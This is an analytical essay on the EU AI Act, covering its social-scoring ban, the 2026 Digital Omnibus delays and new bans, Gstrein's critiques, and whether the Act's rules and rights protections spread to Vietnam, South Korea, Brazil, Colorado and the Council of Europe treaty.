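The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities, so the ban did not apply to the company. The bank's use would have been high-risk because it was credit scoring. The dating site's use would have been neither banned nor high-risk.

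The 2024 Act extends the ban on social scoring to companies, but only for systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred ones. A trustworthiness score probably meets this condition. The score must also lead to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

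A dating site that excludes people for paying their electricity bills late would probably break the ban. A bank that refuses a loan because of missed repayments would not, since the data and the decision both concern debt. The bank's use would still be high-risk, and it could not rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) because the score is a profile. The landlord's case is harder because missed rent helps predict whether a tenant will pay, but money spent in bars is weak evidence. A score based only on rent payments would probably be lawful. Private tenancies are not on the high-risk list, so that score would be high-risk only if it counted as a credit score.

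The same product can therefore be banned, high-risk or neither, depending on the buyer. The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after they began to apply. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Gstrein's expectation that the Court of Justice would have to settle what the bans mean still looks reasonable.

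The 2026 amendments do not change this ban, but they move the start of the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), these duties do not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus clarifies that one earlier sale also exempts later copies of the same model. If the company sells its score to a first bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements. Of the exempt systems, only those meant for public authorities must eventually comply, by August 2030. The GDPR applies to the score throughout.

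### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The postponement is the most important of the 2026 changes. It delays the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. In recital 2, the EU's legislators blame delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national supervision and assessment systems, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They say they want to make the law easier to apply "without reducing the level of protection".

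The delay is strong evidence for Gstrein's doubt about self-assessment and standards. Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, yet the legislators decided that the duties should not begin until the standards and other guidance were ready. Slow work by private standards bodies therefore helped delay people's protection. Because of the delay, no authority or court can yet enforce the Act's core duties, so nobody knows how well they work.

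Other changes are smaller. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to "support the development" of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Deployers can copy parts of a data protection assessment into their rights assessment. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption have to enter less information in the public database. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, which may reduce the overlap between authorities that worried Gstrein.

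The legislators' claim about the level of protection is therefore only partly true. The main requirements for high-risk systems will still apply to most uses, but later than planned, and some people will never benefit from them because of the rule on existing systems.

The Omnibus also adds protection. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers break the ban if they design a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and they have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Users break it only if they set out to make the material.

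In recital 11, the legislators justify these bans partly by the risk to victims' human dignity, and recital 14 cites Article 1 of the Charter. Yet the Omnibus's only legal basis is Article 114, which lets the EU legislate for the internal market. The EU has therefore used a market power to pass a ban that it defends in terms of dignity, which is hard to reconcile with the opposition in Gstrein's title. The idea of dignity also differs from that in the *Omega* case. The German courts held that players could not consent to simulated killing, whereas an adult's explicit consent makes an AI-generated intimate image lawful. The ban on such images protects people's control over how others depict them, and privacy law might have justified it just as well.

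### Gstrein's second essay

In March 2026, while Parliament and the Council were still discussing the Omnibus, Gstrein (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act: A Story without a Plot?* that the EU had lost its way in regulating AI. He objected above all that the Commission had collected specific complaints in workshops and turned them into technical amendments to a law that did not yet fully apply, with no overall idea of what the law was for. He also argued that less paperwork saves companies money but that removing safeguards does not directly produce innovation, because Europe mainly lacks investment and infrastructure.

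He finds that the proposal pleased nobody. The critics he cites attacked it both for removing protection and for leaving too much regulation in place. His references include an open letter calling on the EU to "uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights", a statement by the industry association DigitalEurope headed "AI Act delay is not enough", and a report that France wanted deeper reform.

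In the essay, as in the 2022 article, Gstrein contrasts the GDPR with the AI Act and asks whether the Act was meant to foster fundamental rights and human dignity or merely to standardise products for the market. He mentions dignity only once in the essay and again does not define it.

In other respects he has changed his mind. He now accepts the description of the Act as a hybrid of product safety and rights protection, and thinks it could have been an acceptable, pragmatic solution because the EU regulates markets well. He links its rights protection to Article 16 in particular, although recital 3 confines that article to a few rules for the police. In 2022 he asked whether the EU was acting too hastily, but in 2026 he complains of indecision and praises the original plan to shape AI before it caused harm.

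His view of influence has changed most. In 2022 he saw the wish for a Brussels effect as a possible threat to rights, but in his 2026 essay he treats the loss of that influence as a harm in itself, because it leaves China and the United States to set the direction. If weaker safeguards and weaker influence now go together, as he suggests, then protecting rights and seeking influence were probably compatible all along.

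A weakness of the essay is that Gstrein names no amendment that would leave a particular person worse off, although the postponement and the exemption for existing systems would have been good examples. But he was right about the uncertainty. He wrote that it would take "a legislative miracle" to pass the Omnibus within a couple of weeks, as companies and public bodies needed to have enough notice. Passing it took four months, and until the last week of July they had to prepare for duties that were legally due to start in August.

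## Has the Act become a world standard, and does rights protection travel with it?

Gstrein expected the AI Act to influence the world less than the GDPR had, but still to serve as a point of departure for AI "for years to come". The first forecast can be roughly tested by looking at how far foreign legislators copy the Act and companies apply it abroad. The second is so loose that almost any foreign law with a risk category might confirm it. A more informative test would also cover which parts of the Act other countries and companies adopt, and whether those parts protect anyone.

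### What others predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung expected both a *de facto* and a *de jure* effect for parts of the regime. They thought most of Bradford's conditions favoured the EU, which has a large market, capable regulators and unusually strict rules. Both effects also depended on demand for AI products holding up despite the cost of compliance. The Commission estimated that the draft would add 6–10% to the investment needed to develop a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%.

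The remaining condition, non-divisibility, varies by product. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that companies would often sell a single compliant version of medical devices and some worker-management software worldwide. They expected this to be less common for credit scoring, where markets tend to be regional, and for systems built for governments.

They also saw several reasons why other states might copy the law, including its quality as a model, negotiations in international bodies, and trade with the EU. They thought China was more likely to copy it than the United States, because China had already adopted many EU-inspired laws. But they doubted that China would copy the part that matters most to Gstrein, the protections for individuals against the state's own use of AI.

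Alex Engler, writing for Brookings, expected a more limited effect. He agreed that manufacturers of machines or medical devices would probably follow the European rules everywhere to avoid the cost of a second production line. But those manufacturers would also help write the rules, because the European standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments have a say. A single world standard might therefore emerge without the EU setting it alone.

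For software, Engler distinguished between platforms and local systems. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily run a separate European version, whereas a developer that builds a new model for each employer's vacancies can. Engler thought such a developer might keep logs everywhere, because logging adds little expense once built. But it might well skip careful data cleaning, testing and human oversight outside Europe, since these cost money for every model, so a job applicant in Toronto would get the record-keeping without most of the protection.

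This is a better account than Gstrein's article gives of how rights protection is lost as the Act's rules spread beyond Europe. Nobody can test it yet, because the duties for hiring software will not apply even in Europe until December 2027. The evidence so far comes from foreign legislators and from the rules for general-purpose AI models, which already apply.

### What other legislators have taken

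Risk categories alone are weak evidence that a country borrowed from the AI Act, since regulators used them long before it. Similar definitions of an AI system are even weaker evidence, because the EU based its own on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and other countries may have done the same. The four laws and bills below all have some documented link with the Act, but they differ a good deal in what they kept from it.

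| Place and status | Risk categories | Bans | What affected people get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: law in force since March 2026 | Yes | A different list, which includes using AI to break other laws | A principle that humans oversee important decisions |
| South Korea: law in force since January 2026 | Special duties for "high-impact", generative and frontier AI | No equivalent list | An explanation, where technically and reasonably possible |
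| Brazil: bill passed by the Senate only | Yes | Systems of "excessive risk" | For high-risk systems, an explanation, a right to challenge the decision, and human review |
| Colorado: new law due to apply from January 2027 | Dropped in 2026 | None | Notice and human review |

Vietnam is the clearest case of copying. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, the drafters took many of their concepts from the AI Act. The bans follow the Act less closely. Viet An Law, another firm, lists violations of data protection, intellectual property and cybersecurity rules among them. Vietnam is stricter than the EU about systems already in operation. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives them 12 to 18 months to comply, whereas the amended EU Act exempts many existing high-risk systems indefinitely.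 However, Vietnam is a one-party state, and copying the Act cannot give it the independent courts it lacks.

The link is weaker for South Korea. Eichen describes its AI Basic Act as following in the footsteps of the EU and Colorado, which may mean only that it came later. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* quotes a Seoul lawyer who says that most of the law deals with government support for the industry. Only six of its 43 articles impose obligations on businesses. Yet its purpose clause, which CoinGeek (2026) quotes, begins with the aim "to protect human rights and dignity", whereas Article 1 of the EU's Act does not mention dignity. The Korean law does not, however, include the bans that would have given the word some force.

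Brazil's bill, by contrast, takes a framework inspired by the AI Act and seeks to reinforce the protection of fundamental rights, according to Almada's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025). Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the bill sorts systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. Its right to human review would go beyond the AI Act, which offers only an explanation. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but it has not become law. The Chamber of Deputies planned a vote for 27 May 2026 but did not hold it, and there was still no new date on 21 August, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Canada's comparable bill, which would have regulated "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

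Colorado is the most awkward case for anyone who hoped the Act would spread as the GDPR did. Almada notes that American lawyers described the state's 2024 AI law as influenced by the EU. On 14 May 2026, before that law had begun to apply, the governor signed a replacement that drops the "high-risk" category and the duty to carry out impact assessments. The new law keeps requirements for transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to the law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

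Colorado dropped the parts of its law that most resembled the European model but kept some of the rights for individuals. If product-safety rules spread easily and rights did not, one would expect the opposite. This is probably because companies object more to running a permanent risk-management programme than to telling people about a decision and having someone review it.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about over-regulation, citing as examples the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. The EU institutions reached that agreement in the same month as the repeal, too late to have prompted Colorado's review, but it can't have helped those defending the old law.

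Gstrein's first forecast looks right so far, though comparing the AI Act with the GDPR needs some care because the Act is only two years old. In 2018, when the GDPR was the same age, California passed a privacy act inspired by it, and a Brazilian data protection law on the same model followed. The AI Act has one close copy in force, in Vietnam, and a law that resembles it more loosely in South Korea. A bill has stalled in Brazil, and Colorado has repealed its law.

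American opposition makes a late recovery of the Brussels effect harder. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order against foreign fines and penalties that his administration considers unfair to American companies. The White House has also presented AI regulation as a threat to American technological leadership, according to a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Governments that want good trade relations with the United States now have a reason not to copy the Act, even if they approve of it. Gstrein did not foresee this, although he described American politics as very polarised.

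### General-purpose models and the companies that make them

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, list four basic duties. The provider of a model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, and give documents to the authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

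Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The rules have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

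A company would find it difficult to confine these duties to Europe. Training a large model is so expensive that a developer does it once and sells access everywhere. If it leaves a newspaper's articles out of the training data to comply with European copyright law, its Canadian customers also get a model trained without them. Anyone in the world can read a published summary. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that such models might lead to European rules being followed abroad even without specific provisions, because developers would want products built on their models to be lawful in the EU.

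The Act left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a provider a simple way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain bound by the Act and must show compliance in some other way.

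Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted a European text while their own government was attacking European regulation. That is a real success for the EU, but a signature concerns how a company complies with European law. Proving a *de facto* Brussels effect would require finding a company that changed its conduct outside the EU because of the code. The safety chapter is poor evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023. Greenleaf's example of Anthropic is weak for the same reason.

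The opinion article in The Brussels Times cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies around the world. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures are based outside the EU, with more in the United States than in any other country. This shows that foreign companies know about the Act. But many of them presumably sell in Europe, where they have to comply anyway, and a mention in a corporate report is not evidence of how a company treats customers outside the EU. The writer concedes that "influence is not the same as impact" and mentions that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services.

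### The risk of exporting weak protection

Suppose that the Act does spread. In 2024 Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that this could be bad for fundamental rights. Almada returns to part of their argument in his 2025 article, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it put their protection into a market law and used the methods of product safety.
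2. Those methods treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty lift, but badly for harms that nobody can quantify, or that build up from many small wrongs.
3. The Act can spread all the same, at least for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, because the EU market is valuable and many developers build on the same few models.
4. Companies and the public abroad will then assume that a product which meets the European rules respects people's rights. Legislators who lack technical expertise may copy the rules for the same reason.
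5. The world ends up with a standard that neglects the values the EU wanted to promote.

The second step is the strongest, and it fits the weaknesses of self-assessment that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in the draft. The fourth is a guess about what people will believe. The third has become less certain since 2024. Almada himself now expects the Act to have less influence than the GDPR, partly because some countries lack the expertise to apply its rules and others want to develop their own. If few countries copy the Act, the damage from copying it will be limited.

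A weak rule may still be better than what a country had before. If Vietnam would otherwise have had no duties for high-risk AI, importing imperfect ones is a gain for the people there. Almada and Radu therefore need to show that the European model displaced something better. Their explanation of the Act's weakness suggests that this need not happen, since other states do not share the EU's limited powers and can add whatever rights they like, as Brazil's Senate did.

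Displacement seemed most likely at the Council of Europe, which was negotiating the first international treaty on AI at the same time. An early draft of the treaty relied on general principles, including human dignity, and covered all AI systems instead of concentrating on high-risk ones. The Commission negotiated for the EU, and its draft instructions were to seek a risk-based treaty fully compatible with the AI Act. Almada and Radu feared that the EU would shut down the one forum that could have repaired the Act's defects.

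The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. Its text only partly confirms their fear, because European pressure evidently did not turn the treaty into a product-safety law. The convention calls for measures scaled to risk, but Article 7 also requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. Other articles call for effective remedies and for procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects someone's rights. The AI Act contains no general duty of this kind.

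The convention has more serious weaknesses. A state can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or deal with those companies through "other appropriate measures", and it need not apply the convention to national security. The gap for private companies can't come from the AI Act, which binds them directly. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention in September 2024, but it binds only states that ratify it and needs five ratifications to enter into force. Its principles are also broad enough for a government to claim that its existing law satisfies them.

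### One experiment among several

People who hope for a Brussels effect and people who fear its side effects both assume that the EU leads and others follow. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts this. He prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which several jurisdictions face the same uncertain problem, try different solutions, watch each other's results and copy selectively, with nobody setting the rules for everyone.

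Crum gives two kinds of reason, the first of which is technological. Internet platforms depend on networks that are hard to split by country, but customers can replace one AI application with another fairly easily, and developers can adapt applications to each market. He therefore considers AI "far from non-divisible". This argument is convincing for applications such as hiring software, but less so for the large models they run on.

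His second reason is that the Act leaves too much open to serve as a template. It mostly prescribes procedures, and it contains two competing systems, with national authorities supervising most high-risk applications and the Commission supervising general-purpose models. Crum thinks other countries may copy the bans, which are concrete, although South Korea did not. He thinks they are unlikely to adopt the whole Act.

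Some events fit Crum's theory well. The EU took its definition of AI from the OECD, and Colorado revised its law after watching the debate elsewhere. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, all EU member states and China supported a joint statement that addressed many of the same issues as the Act without mentioning it. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

But experimentalism requires results to learn from, and there are hardly any. Colorado repealed its first law before it applied, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems before anyone could see whether they worked. Both changed course because of cost, missing standards and political pressure, which suggests that legislators have been influenced more by each other's doubts than by each other's findings.

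Gstrein was somewhat more hopeful after the Act's adoption than in 2022. In August 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that the Act "seems bound to become a global benchmark", though in their conclusion they wrote only of "significant potential". They still doubted that it would repeat the GDPR's success, and this time they gave reasons. They cited the long history of data protection law, which Gstrein and Zwitter had stressed in 2021, and added that AI keeps changing and that Europe has less influence in it than the United States or China.

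This repeats the 2022 forecast with better arguments, but Gstrein and colleagues added that success would depend on effective enforcement, cooperation within and beyond Europe, and the EU's ability to adapt. They warned in particular that national authorities might differ in skill and zeal, as they had under the GDPR, when other regulators accused Ireland's regulator of being too cautious with the American technology companies based there.
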